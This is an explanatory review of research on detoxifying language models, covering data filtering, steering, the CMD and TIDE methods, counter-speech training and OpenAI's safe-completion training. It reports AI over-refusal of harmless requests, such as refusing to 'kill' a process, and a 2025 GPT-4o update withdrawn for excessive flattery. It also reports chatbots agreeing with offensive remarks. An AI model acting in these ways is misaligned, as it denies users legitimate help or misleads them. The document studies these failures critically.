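Filtering toxic text out of the training data reduces what a model can learn about toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) measured this by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of two text collections, the Pile and C4. The strictest toxicity filter removed 40% of the Pile and reduced the model's measured toxicity from 88.9 to 78.5 on toxic prompts and from 44.4 to 31.4 on non-toxic ones. The filtered model was about 2.7% worse at identifying toxic text, even after further training on that task.

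Removing the least toxic documents from C4 made the model better at recognising toxicity, but the model also generated more of it. Strictly filtering toxic text out of C4 also lowered scores on ordinary question answering by 2.7% on average, perhaps only because the model had less text to learn from. The losses are small, but they matter to a designer who wants a model to moderate comments or to monitor its own output.

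Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and argue that toxic data can make later detoxification easier. They trained the one-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%.

In Li and colleagues' explanation, a network with more concepts than dimensions has to represent some of them in overlapping directions. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy network, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's internal activity more accurately when the training data included 4chan. If toxicity has a more distinct direction, a designer should be able to steer away from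 it with less effect on everything else.

The next table shows average toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text indicates the damage to general ability.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, RTP | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 31.2 | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, medium | 20.4 | 28.3 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 13.3 | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 46.1 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
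| 10% 4chan, weak | 20.1 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 14.3 | 8.2 | 2.85 |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was less toxic with weak steering than the C4 model with strong steering, at a much lower loss. The advantage on RTP was smaller. Weak steering of the 4chan model matched medium steering of the C4 model at a slightly lower loss, but the two were almost equal at the next level up. The advantage was larger with preference alignment. With DPO, toxicity on RTP was 13.0 for the 4chan model and 29.7 for the C4 model, at nearly the same loss.

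The unsteered 4chan model was considerably more toxic, so this approach makes sense only if the developer controls all later training and use. The best share of 4chan text for steering was about 10%, but a larger model or another source of toxic text might need a different share. Steering also helped against adversarial prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time with the 4chan model and 46% with the C4 model. With 200 prompts each, that difference could be due to chance.

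IF-Guide also supports keeping toxic text in the training data, because penalising toxic tokens worked much better than deleting toxic documents. Both results suggest that a model needs examples of hostility to learn what to avoid. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that how far toxicity can be separated from subject matter depends partly on the training data. A model that had seen more abuse might therefore lose less relevance when a designer steers it away from abuse. The study did not test this directly, since it measured loss on ordinary web text rather than on continuations of hostile prompts.

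## Experiments that clean the prompt before continuing it

Tang and colleagues change a hostile prompt before the model continues it. They argue that because a model produces text to match its context, designers should make the context civil and let the model follow it. They prefer this to a refusal, which they consider unfriendly to users in settings such as mediation. Steering and further training leave the prompt unchanged, so they have to work against the continuations it makes likely.

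In the earlier toy case, 44% of the toxic prompt's continuations were on the subject after an ideal ban on toxic text. Without any ban, 67% of the neutral prompt's continuations were both civil and on the subject. Rewriting the toxic prompt as the neutral one would therefore do better than the ban, provided that the rewrite kept the subject.

### Masking the toxic words

In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues used the Perspective API to find the toxic segments in RTP prompts and replaced them with a placeholder. GPT2-XL, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct then continued both versions, and the continuations of the masked prompts were much less toxic.

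The rest of each prompt stayed the same, so the difference must come from the masked words or from the placeholder, which is unusual text.

Masking also weakened the link between toxicity and similarity to the prompt. Before masking, the continuations most similar to their prompts tended to be the most toxic, partly because shared hostility raises similarity scores. After masking, even very similar continuations were much less toxic.

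The models could not do this cleaning by themselves. Given four worked examples, GPT2-XL located 3.8% of the segments that the Perspective API flagged, LLaMA2-7B 12.5% and Mistral-7B-Instruct 13.1%. When the models rewrote the prompts, the results still had an average toxicity between 0.49 and 0.63.

Newer models are probably better at this. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B caught every toxic sentence in a ToxiGen test and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the non-toxic ones, compared with 53% for its base version. But judging a whole sentence is easier than locating the words that make it toxic, so this result does not overturn the earlier one.

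### How CMD works

Tang and colleagues train the model to clean a prompt before continuing it, a method they call Context-aware Model self-Detoxification (CMD). The training set has 15,000 examples, two-thirds of them from toxic prompts.

To make an example from a toxic prompt, a small network first scores each two-word segment and flags those that score at least 0.3. Two-word segments are a compromise between staying close to the original prompt and reducing toxicity. Masking single words left prompts with a similarity of 0.83 to the originals and a toxicity of 0.20, while masking three words at a time lowered similarity to 0.73 and toxicity to 0.15.

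A second model fills the gaps with civil text. It tries up to five times to produce a non-toxic prompt close in meaning to the original, and the example is dropped if every attempt fails. The model in training then writes several continuations of the cleaned prompt. The continuation with the lowest Perspective score becomes the target, and the toxic ones become negative examples.

Finally, a template joins the steps into one text: the original prompt, a statement that it is toxic, the prompt with placeholders, the cleaned prompt and the continuation. If the original prompt is civil, the text contains only the prompt, a statement that it is not toxic, and the continuation. After training on these texts, the model writes the whole chain itself, without helper models. The toxic prompt is still in the context when the model writes the continuation, so the model has to learn to follow the cleaned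 prompt instead.

A civil prompt can still lead to a toxic continuation, so the training adds a contrastive loss to the usual next-token loss:

total loss = next-token loss + α × L

L = −log [exp(cos(h, y⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(h, yᵢ)/τ)]

Here h is a vector representing the model's output, y⁺ represents the least toxic continuation, and the sum runs over all the candidates yᵢ, including y⁺. The constants α and τ are both 1. Suppose there are five candidates, and the output has a cosine of 0.9 with y⁺ and 0.5 with each of the four toxic candidates. L is then 1.30. Swapping the two cosines raises L to 1.94.

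The candidates all continue the same cleaned prompt, so they should mostly share a subject and differ in tone. The contrastive loss can therefore reward civility without rewarding a change of subject, as preference alignment can. Tang and colleagues found that the contrastive loss made the output considerably less toxic and affected text quality only slightly.

### Results on toxic prompts

The main test compared CMD with four other methods on GPT2-XL, using 25 continuations per prompt. DExperts and GeDi adjust token probabilities, ToxicReversal steers the model's internal activity, and SGEAT trains the model further on non-toxic text.

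| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts (%) | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts (%) | Perplexity, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 25.6 | 41.3 |
| DExperts | 56.1 | 12.6 | 65.9 |
| GeDi | 3.5 | 5.3 | 200.1 |
| ToxicReversal | 62.5 | 12.2 | 46.3 |
| SGEAT | 68.0 | 17.2 | 33.0 |
| CMD | 17.0 | 4.2 | 30.4 |

CMD had the lowest perplexity, and only GeDi had a lower toxicity probability after toxic prompts. CMD also reduced the toxicity probability of larger models after toxic prompts, from 79% to 6% for LLaMA2-7B and from 74.5% to 9.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Perplexity fell for both models.

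People also compared CMD's continuations with those of the other methods. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons in which they favoured CMD, then the percentage in which they favoured the other method. The rest were ties.

| Alternative | More coherent | Closer in meaning to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 43 / 11 | 37 / 34 |
| GeDi | 74 / 7 | 69 / 14 |
| ToxicReversal | 29 / 12 | 36 / 17 |
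| SGEAT | 18 / 11 | 25 / 14 |

The percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests 100 comparisons per alternative. With so few, CMD and DExperts are effectively tied on closeness in meaning, and CMD's lead over SGEAT could be due to chance. The ratings do show that CMD stayed much closer to the prompt than GeDi did.

### Problems with the published figures

Some of these numbers conflict with one another or with the paper's text, and the conflicts remain in the 2024 revision.

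Tang and colleagues describe a test set of 9,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic prompts, but the text has probably reversed the two numbers. They report that unmodified GPT2-XL has a toxicity probability of 80.5% on toxic prompts, 25.6% on non-toxic prompts and 31.1% overall. The overall figure would be 75% if nine-tenths of the prompts were toxic, and 31.1% if one-tenth were. The other methods' figures also fit one-tenth.

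The test may also have been smaller than described. Except for DExperts, every percentage for toxic prompts is a multiple of 0.5, and every percentage for non-toxic prompts corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 1,800. These results would fit a test with 200 toxic and 1,800 non-toxic prompts. CMD's 17% would then have a margin of error of about 5 points, still much smaller than the drop from 80.5%.

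At least one of GeDi's two scores on toxic prompts must be wrong. Its expected maximum toxicity is 0.64, but its toxicity probability is 3.5%, which means that 96.5% of prompts had a maximum below 0.5. Even if the rest had the highest possible score of 1, the average would be at most 0.52.

The 3.5% figure is the more doubtful of the two. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) ran GeDi with a smaller GPT-2 on RTP's most challenging prompts and found at least one toxic continuation for 25% of them, even though it generated only three per prompt. GeDi may therefore be less effective on toxic prompts than the table suggests. If so, CMD could be the safest method listed there.

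GeDi's perplexity also looks unusually high, at nearly five times that of unmodified GPT2-XL. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a 2.3-fold increase for GPT-2 Large. Tang and colleagues had to reimplement GeDi for GPT2-XL, and their version may have degraded the text more than the original implementation does.

The last discrepancy is probably harmless. CMD's overall toxicity probability is 5.5% in the main results but 0.32% in two later tables. If 5.5% of prompts have at least one toxic continuation in 25, then at least 0.22% of all continuations are toxic, which is consistent with the 0.32%. The later tables therefore probably give the share of individual continuations that are toxic. The figures for Flan-T5 and LLaMA2-7B also fit this explanation.

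### How much of the benefit comes from cleaning

Tang and colleagues also built two simple pipelines that clean the prompt with separate tools and pass the result to a model without CMD's training. One masks the toxic segments and refills them, and the other paraphrases the prompt. Similarity is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | CMD | Refilling | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of cleaned prompt to original | 85.71 | 74.51 | 72.95 |
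| Similarity of continuation to prompt | 43.96 | 46.68 | 44.63 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Toxic continuations (%) | 0.32 | 2.89 | 1.20 |
| Perplexity | 30.4 | 44.6 | 32.8 |

Unmodified GPT2-XL had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.40 overall and 0.37 after non-toxic prompts. The overall figure would fall to 0.37 if cleaning made every toxic prompt as safe as a typical non-toxic one, and the refilling pipeline came close to that limit, at 0.38. Cleaning alone can therefore remove most of the extra risk from toxic prompts, but not the risk from non-toxic ones.

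Most of CMD's further reduction, from 0.38 to 0.18, must come from training the model on civil continuations and against toxic ones. The results on non-toxic prompts support this, since CMD cut the toxicity probability from 25.6% to 4.2% even though those prompts had little to clean.

Toxic prompts remained riskier than non-toxic ones with CMD. Using the earlier conversion to individual continuations, they were about 5.4 times as risky for unmodified GPT2-XL and 4.3 times as risky with CMD. The remaining gap could come from the roughly 7% of toxic segments that the trained model missed, or from the original wording, which stays in the model's context.

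Other researchers found a smaller benefit. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, training the instruction-tuned, 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on CMD's data reduced its share of toxic responses from 26.8% to 14.4%. The prompts came from ToxiGen, which contains few slurs for a method like CMD to replace.

The same paper also proposes a method that cleans the output instead. The model checks each word it writes against a list of warning signs it compiled, and rewrites any sentence it judges toxic. Preference training on the pairs of original and rewritten sentences reduced the share to 11.4%.

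### Relevance to the original prompt

A continuation can fit the cleaned prompt but not what the user wrote. This is a bigger problem when the toxic words carry part of the user's meaning. Removing "the hell" from "What the hell are you going to do about the" doesn't change the question, but replacing "useless" with "new to the job" in the opening about the manager removes the accusation the user wanted to make.

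Even a small deletion can destroy a prompt's meaning. One of the worked examples that Tang and colleagues gave the untrained models begins with a crude idiom for the moment when trouble starts. Deleting the crude part leaves "Thus the fan insects will prove to be", which is inoffensive but makes no sense.

Another of their prompts uses an obscenity while mentioning all the bad things that anyone with a Wikipedia page has ever done. CMD replaced only the obscenity. The refilling pipeline also dropped "bad", and the paraphrasing pipeline changed the subject to the bad work of Wikipedia pages. Both pipelines lost some of the prompt's meaning and still produced rude continuations.

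Training data can cause the same fault. *Text Detoxification* (2025) observes that the rewrites in public datasets of toxic sentences often change the original's stance. A model trained on such pairs may learn to soften or reverse opinions when it removes toxic wording.

The similarity scores are inconclusive. CMD's cleaned prompts were much closer to the originals than the pipelines' were, but its continuations scored slightly lower for similarity to the prompt (43.96, against 46.68 for the refilling pipeline and 44.63 for the other). The measure is known to favour continuations that share the prompt's hostility, but the refilling pipeline's extra toxic continuations can explain only part of its 2.7-point lead. It produced 2.57 percentage points more of them than CMD, which would raise its average by only about 1.4 points even if each had a perfect similarity of 100. Milder hostility, below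 the 0.5 toxicity cut-off, could account for the rest.

Similarity to the cleaned prompt would be an even weaker measure of how well a continuation fits the user's meaning. The cleaned prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.857 to the originals (an angle of 31 degrees). At that similarity, a continuation with a cosine of 0.44 to the cleaned prompt could have a cosine to the original of anywhere from −0.09 to 0.84. The human ratings are more informative because the raters compared each continuation directly with a prompt. But if their prompts had the same mix as the test set, only about a tenth were toxic, and those are the only prompts whose meaning cleaning could distort.

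### Adjusting the prompt without changing its words

In February 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias proposed altering the prompt without changing its visible text. A language model converts each token into an embedding before processing it. Their method, TIDE, slightly changes these embeddings while the model is in use and requires no training.

Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation they produce. TIDE adds N different sets of random noise, U₁ to U_N, and has the model write a continuation each time. It then estimates the direction in which toxicity rises fastest:

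g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

The constant μ sets the size of the noise. If a Uᵢ lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.7, it gets a negative weight in g. TIDE moves X a fixed distance in the direction opposite to g, and therefore towards that Uᵢ. It repeats this up to ten times, until the continuation scores below 0.5. N was 8 or 16 in the main tests, and the average number of rounds never exceeded about 3.

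The next table gives results for GPT-2 Large on 1,199 of RTP's most challenging prompts, with three continuations each. RAD uses a trained reward model to adjust token probabilities during decoding. Sampling was nearly deterministic, so these perplexities are much lower than those in the CMD experiments.

| Method | Toxicity probability (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 56.2 | 4.18 |
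| GeDi | 25.0 | 7.46 |
| RAD, weaker setting | 12.0 | 5.50 |
| RAD, stronger setting | 6.6 | 6.25 |
| TIDE | 0.3 | 5.53 |

TIDE's 0.3% is partly due to its design, since the method keeps going until the Perspective score falls below the cut-off that also defines a toxic continuation. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the text with Detoxify, the average maximum toxicity was 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD at a similar perplexity. The difference was larger on Qwen3-4B, with 0.091 for TIDE and 0.237 for RAD.

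Rejection sampling, which draws continuations until one is non-toxic, would be a more demanding comparison for TIDE. With ordinary random sampling, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 99.1% of the prompts. If all prompts were equally likely to lead to toxic text, about 17% of continuations would be toxic, and getting a non-toxic one would take 1.2 tries on average. In the same test, TIDE generated 72 continuations per round for an average of 2.2 rounds, and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0. Some prompts are much harder than average, and for those TIDE may be worth the extra computation and higher perplexity.

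Surprisingly, every embedding that TIDE altered still decoded to its original token. In this sense TIDE avoids the objection to rewriting, since the user's words are unchanged, but the model may still respond to a different meaning. The only limit on the change is that the new embeddings must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with the old ones, which allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. Raising this minimum kept the continuations closer to those of the unmodified model but also made them more toxic. The experiment measured perplexity but not relevance, so it is unclear how well the continuations stay on the prompt's subject.

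### Acting before, during or after generation

Cleaning a prompt also depends on someone's judgement of what needs cleaning, and users differ on this. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, July 2026) compares seven methods, taking these differences into account. It uses PRISM, a collection of chatbot responses with ratings from individual users.

For each user, they calculated a sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, by averaging the toxicity of the responses the user rated, with more weight on disliked responses. They then measured how much the toxicity scores of a new response differed from those of the response the user had liked best. The table shows how much each method reduced this error for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with the standard deviation over three runs.

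| Method | Stage | Reduction in error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL: adds guidance and examples to the prompt | Before | 47.4 ± 7.0 |
| PCAA: steers internal activity | During | 34.6 ± 0.9 |
| CGD: penalises tokens that a classifier rates as toxic | During | 33.6 ± 8.5 |
| CRR-L₁: picks one of several finished responses | After | 31.2 ± 3.9 |
| EADS: contrasts civil and toxic versions of the context | During | 28.9 ± 5.2 |
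| CRR-M: as CRR-L₁, with another distance measure | After | 28.5 ± 3.9 |
| PBPO: rewrites the prompt | Before | 28.4 ± 8.6 |

The best and worst results both came from methods that act on the prompt, so where a method intervenes matters less than what it does there. URIAL leaves the user's words unchanged, while PBPO has another model neutralise them. Results varied enough between runs that PBPO is not clearly worse than the methods ranked just above it.

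In one example, PBPO rewrote the prompt "Males being falsely accused of sexual harassment" as "Unjust accusations against men regarding sexual misconduct". The error grew by 67%, even though the two prompts mean nearly the same thing. With URIAL, which kept the original wording, the error shrank by 65%.

This is only indirect evidence about CMD. PBPO gives the model the original prompt along with the rewrite, so any hostility stays in the context, and Llama wasn't trained to follow the cleaned version. In addition, a quarter of the 200 test prompts were harmless controls. The error compares only toxicity scores, not relevance.

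URIAL achieved the largest reductions but had the lowest accuracy on MMLU, and its improvements were barely more concentrated on each user's own sensitivities than expected by chance. Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that it mostly made the output safer for everyone. PCAA, CGD and the two methods that choose among finished responses achieved smaller reductions but matched individual users better.

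The sensitivities are rough estimates. A user who happened to receive many insulting responses will seem sensitive to insults, and Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect such exposure or errors in the Perspective API. Still, the variation between users is a problem for CMD, which applies one threshold to everyone. Someone who minds insults but not swearing would want the accusation in a prompt softened and the obscenities left in, while another user might want the reverse.

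## Chat assistants that answer a toxic message instead of continuing it

Cleaning a prompt requires deciding which of the user's words to remove, but an assistant that replies to the message can leave them all in place. If someone types "Our new manager is so useless", the assistant could add an insult, ask what went wrong, object to the word "useless" or decline to criticise a stranger. All four replies address the message, so staying on topic no longer favours the insult.

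Replying also creates a new difficulty because a reply has a stance, meaning it can agree with the message, disagree with it or stay neutral. A toxicity scorer that is given only the reply would pass "I know, right?" because the words aren't rude, even when the reply endorses a slur against immigrants.

### How often early chatbots agreed with offensive remarks

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, studied stance in 2,000 Reddit threads. They had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, write the next comment in each thread. Five crowdworkers per thread judged which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with those before it.

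Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive comments. The two models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to answer offensive comments unless they agree. If so, a model trained on the replies learns from the users who agreed but not from those who disapproved and didn't reply.

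The researchers chose half the threads because the last comment looked offensive, which may have inflated the 42%. But when they ran automatic classifiers on 5 million threads, users were again about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with inoffensive ones. This is better evidence than RTP's balanced sample that hostile text on the web attracts more hostile text.

They then had two people rate replies to 250 threads that ended with an offensive comment. Blender is a Facebook chatbot trained first on Reddit and then on polite conversations. The last two rows show versions of DialoGPT that the researchers trained further on replies labelled by their classifiers. They trained one version only on safe, neutral replies. They trained the other on all kinds of replies, each marked with a label, and gave it the "safe" and "neutral" labels when it generated replies.

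| Model | Plausible reply (%) | Agrees (%) | Disagrees (%) | Offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2 | 21.2 | 7.2 | 26.0 |
| Blender | 91.2 | 26.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| DialoGPT, safe and neutral replies | 77.2 | 17.2 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| DialoGPT, labelled replies | 84.0 | 21.6 | 9.2 | 22.8 |

Blender was the least offensive model, and it both agreed and disagreed most often. Its agreement frequently began with phrases such as "I know right?" It took a side in 40% of its replies, compared with 28% for DialoGPT, but only 64% of those replies agreed, compared with 75% for DialoGPT. Blender may therefore have agreed more often because it took a side more often, rather than because it was more likely to side with offensive remarks.

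Training DialoGPT on safe and neutral replies made its replies less offensive and more plausible, meaning grammatical and fitting in context. The results show no sign that civility made the replies fit the conversation less well, although the extra training on Reddit threads may explain some of the improvement. Agreement also fell, from 53 threads to 43, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

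The retrained model still objected to only 8% of the offensive comments. Baheti and colleagues had found only about 10,000 clear disagreements in their 5 million threads and left them out of the training data, so the model had many examples of neutral replies but none chosen to teach it to object.

Filtering for bad words had a similar limitation. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, but the model could still insult people without profanity. It was offensive less than half as often as GPT-3, and only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% for GPT-3 and 66% for Reddit users.

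### Training on counter-speech

Counter-speech challenges a hateful remark, often with reasons, and can provide the examples of civil objection that DialoGPT lacked. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) trained two small chat models on counter-speech dialogues. They trained other copies by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a hate speech classifier.

Counter-speech and reinforcement learning reduced toxicity about equally on toxic prompts from RTP's most challenging set. For RedPajama 3B, the share of toxic completions fell from 13% to 9% with counter-speech and to 10% with reinforcement learning. For Falcon 7B, it fell from 10% to 8% with either method.

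They differed in how the models used the prompt. Scalena and colleagues used the gradients of the model's output to estimate how strongly each prompt token influenced each token of the response. They scaled these scores to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which is high when the influence is spread evenly. For a four-token prompt, equal scores of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one token scores 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats.

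Counter-speech training spread influence more evenly across the words of the prompt, while reinforcement learning changed the pattern little. In the original and reinforcement-trained models, entropy was low for the first few tokens and then rose steeply, so particular prompt words strongly affected how the response began. A good rebuttal depends on the whole claim, but a model that reacts to one insulting word might well match that word's tone instead.

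However, because the scores always add up to 1, they show only how much each prompt word mattered relative to the others, not how much the prompt mattered overall. A model that gave the same stock rebuke to every hostile message could also have evenly spread scores. One published reply looks somewhat like a stock rebuke. When the prompt calls a woman named Joanna a crude name and tells her to shut up, the counter-speech model replies that having a different opinion doesn't make someone what Joanna was called, though the prompt never mentioned a difference of opinion.

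The other examples favour counter-speech more clearly. In response to a racist remark about people's looks, the counter-speech version of Falcon calls the statement offensive and explains the harm it does. The reinforcement-trained version praises the remark as a "remarkable piece of prose" and then becomes friendly. Its text scored 0.32 for toxicity, below the usual cut-off, so a scorer that ignores stance would count it as a success.

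Scalena and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. The study supports counter-speech as a promising source of training data, but nobody rated the relevance of the replies, so it doesn't show how much more relevant they become.

### Chat models that go back to continuing text

An assistant's training does not stop it from continuing hostile text when the input calls for it. Each ToxiGen prompt in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* is a list of statements about a minority group, which the four instruction-tuned models had to continue. The high share of toxic outputs is therefore weak evidence of how often the models would insult a user who made such a remark in conversation.

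The table gives the results before and after the paper's training on the models' own rewritten sentences.

| Model | Toxic before → after (%) | Perplexity before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 → 20.0 | 1.85 → 4.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 → 21.5 | 2.77 → 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 → 8.0 | 5.38 → 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1 → 13.7 | 2.11 → 4.82 |

Perplexity rose for three of the models, which could partly reflect less repetition. Text with a perplexity of 1.85 is so predictable that it may be repetitive. In a published example, Llama 3.1 makes the same claim about Native Americans three times in slightly different words.

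The same four models often wrote hateful continuations, but when they were asked to rewrite the sentences they had classified as toxic, at most 0.02% of the results were toxic. They could produce civil text when asked for it, so the toxicity of their output depended heavily on the task.

But rewriting a message differs from replying to it. The instructions require the model to keep the core message while using positive language and avoiding stereotypes. One worked example turns "That idea is dumb and won't work" into a suggestion that the idea might need some refinement, which softens the judgment as well as the wording. When the core message is itself a stereotype, the model can't both keep the message and avoid stereotypes. A reply avoids this conflict because it can discuss the stereotype and reject it.

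### What refusal costs

The simplest safeguard is not to answer. According to Baheti and colleagues, systems such as GPT-3 and Blender stopped producing output when a classifier detected offensive input. They also mention chatbots that other researchers trained in 2020 to change the subject instead.

These safeguards depend on recognising harmful messages, and classifiers make mistakes. Someone who reports a racist insult has to repeat it, and may be refused help as a result. Toxicity scorers are known to make errors on identity terms and dialect, which suggests that the groups most often targeted by abuse would also be wrongly refused more often than others.

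Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. A well-known example is refusing to tell a programmer how to "kill" a process, which just means stopping a running program. There is no point in removing the word from the prompt, because the model only needs to understand it correctly.

OpenAI changed its training in 2025 partly to address this problem. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier training taught models to comply with requests they judged acceptable and refuse the rest. The new training is based on judging the response rather than the request, which lets a model answer directly, give only the parts or level of detail that are safe, or decline and offer an alternative.

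During reinforcement learning, one model scores a response's helpfulness h and another scores its safety s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product, h × s. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

Suppose a user has argued with a colleague about a missed shift and asks for a message that mocks the colleague's religion. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

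| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message as requested | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Museum opening hours | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A firm message about the missed shift | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If the reward were the average of the two scores, the museum hours and the abusive message would both get 0.5. Multiplying the scores means that a response needs both qualities to get a high reward.

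Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, on topics including hate speech. They compared two pairs of models. The first pair's training differed only in the safety method, and the second pair were released models, o3 (trained to refuse) and GPT-5 Thinking (trained with safe completion). An automatic grader judged whether each response was safe, then rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

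In the controlled comparison, safe completion made responses to ambiguous requests safer. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious requests overall, though it improved on malicious requests involving hate. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than a full point on malicious ones. Of the two released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones, but the models also differ in many other ways.

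A one-point gain on this scale does not necessarily mean a much more relevant answer. A bare refusal and an off-topic response both score 1, while general safety advice that doesn't do the task scores 2. For example, advice about respectful language in response to a translation request would score 2.

For 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal behaviour, people also judged the safety of each response and chose the more helpful of the two, with ties allowed.

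| Model | Judged safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled test, safe completion | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

The human ratings show that a response can become more helpful without becoming less safe. The raters saw no prompts chosen for hate or abuse, so the ratings don't directly show whether this holds for hostile messages. Insults also differ from dangerous instructions, because a general account of how car thieves work may satisfy a curious user, but there is no equally useful general version of an insult.

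The study gives only limited evidence on over-refusal. Helpfulness on harmless requests rose only slightly, so either models with the older training seldom refused them or safe completion did not fully fix over-refusal. In a separate test of 620 biology prompts, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety, but that result averages risky prompts together with harmless ones that only looked dangerous.

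OpenAI has adopted safe completion more widely, making it the refusal style in its published rules in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It withdrew GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's withdrawal for August, so the published figures describe models that ChatGPT users no longer use.

### Tasks that need toxic words

Some tasks cannot be done well in civil language. If someone receives a threatening letter in German and asks for an English version, a polite translation is a bad one, because the recipient needs to know that the letter is a threat. Better steering would not help in such cases, because the conflict between following the prompt and avoiding toxic output is logical rather than statistical.

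In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the company's rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the models to comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify or correct text that the user supplies, even if they would not normally produce such content. The models must not add new disallowed material or fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that transforming text the user already has creates little extra risk, and it lists content moderation and annotation among the legitimate uses.

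OpenAI forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups but allows models to depict it in critical, analytical or educational settings. In one example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of the harm. The approved answer quotes a line from an antisemitic leaflet, labels it as propaganda and explains why it is dehumanising. Quoting the same line without critical framing would break the rule. A scorer that looks for toxic phrases could give both answers a high toxicity score.

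The right response is less clear in fiction, because a novel about racism may need a racist character who speaks convincingly. OpenAI includes artistic contexts among the exceptions to its rule on erotica and gore, but does not mention them in its rule on hateful content. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic lists refusing to engage with fiction among the failings of an overcautious assistant. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement about context and likely harm than OpenAI does.

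OpenAI treats ordinary abuse more leniently than hate. Its models should not be gratuitously abusive by default, but a user can explicitly ask for abuse. For example, when a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, the approved answer is a series of jokes about the professor's height and hair, and a refusal counts as a mistake.

This default also covers hostile messages that do not ask for abuse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that they hate a coworker who types slowly. In the approved reply, the assistant says that this sounds frustrating. The reply that breaks the rule is also relevant, but it copies the user's hostility by joining in with sarcasm about the coworker.

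The difference comes from how OpenAI ranks its instructions. Context alone can override the weakest kind, called guidelines. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing. The rule against abuse ranks higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it, so an angry tone is not supposed to count as permission to insult someone.

OpenAI revised the rules again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those revisions list guidance for teenagers and small edits, among other things, but no change to the treatment of hateful content or transformed text.

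Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the *Model Spec* as a framework for how the company wants models to act, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports significant gaps. One of its examples is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

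*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports one test in which training against toxic output did not make a model worse at recognising abuse, a possible side effect that would matter for moderation. After the training, Llama 3.2 3B classified tweets for implicit hate with 84% accuracy, up from 76%. A measure of how well it ranked hateful tweets above others, which does not depend on the classification threshold, rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Much of the accuracy gain may therefore come from a better threshold rather than a better understanding of hate.

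### Grok in July 2025

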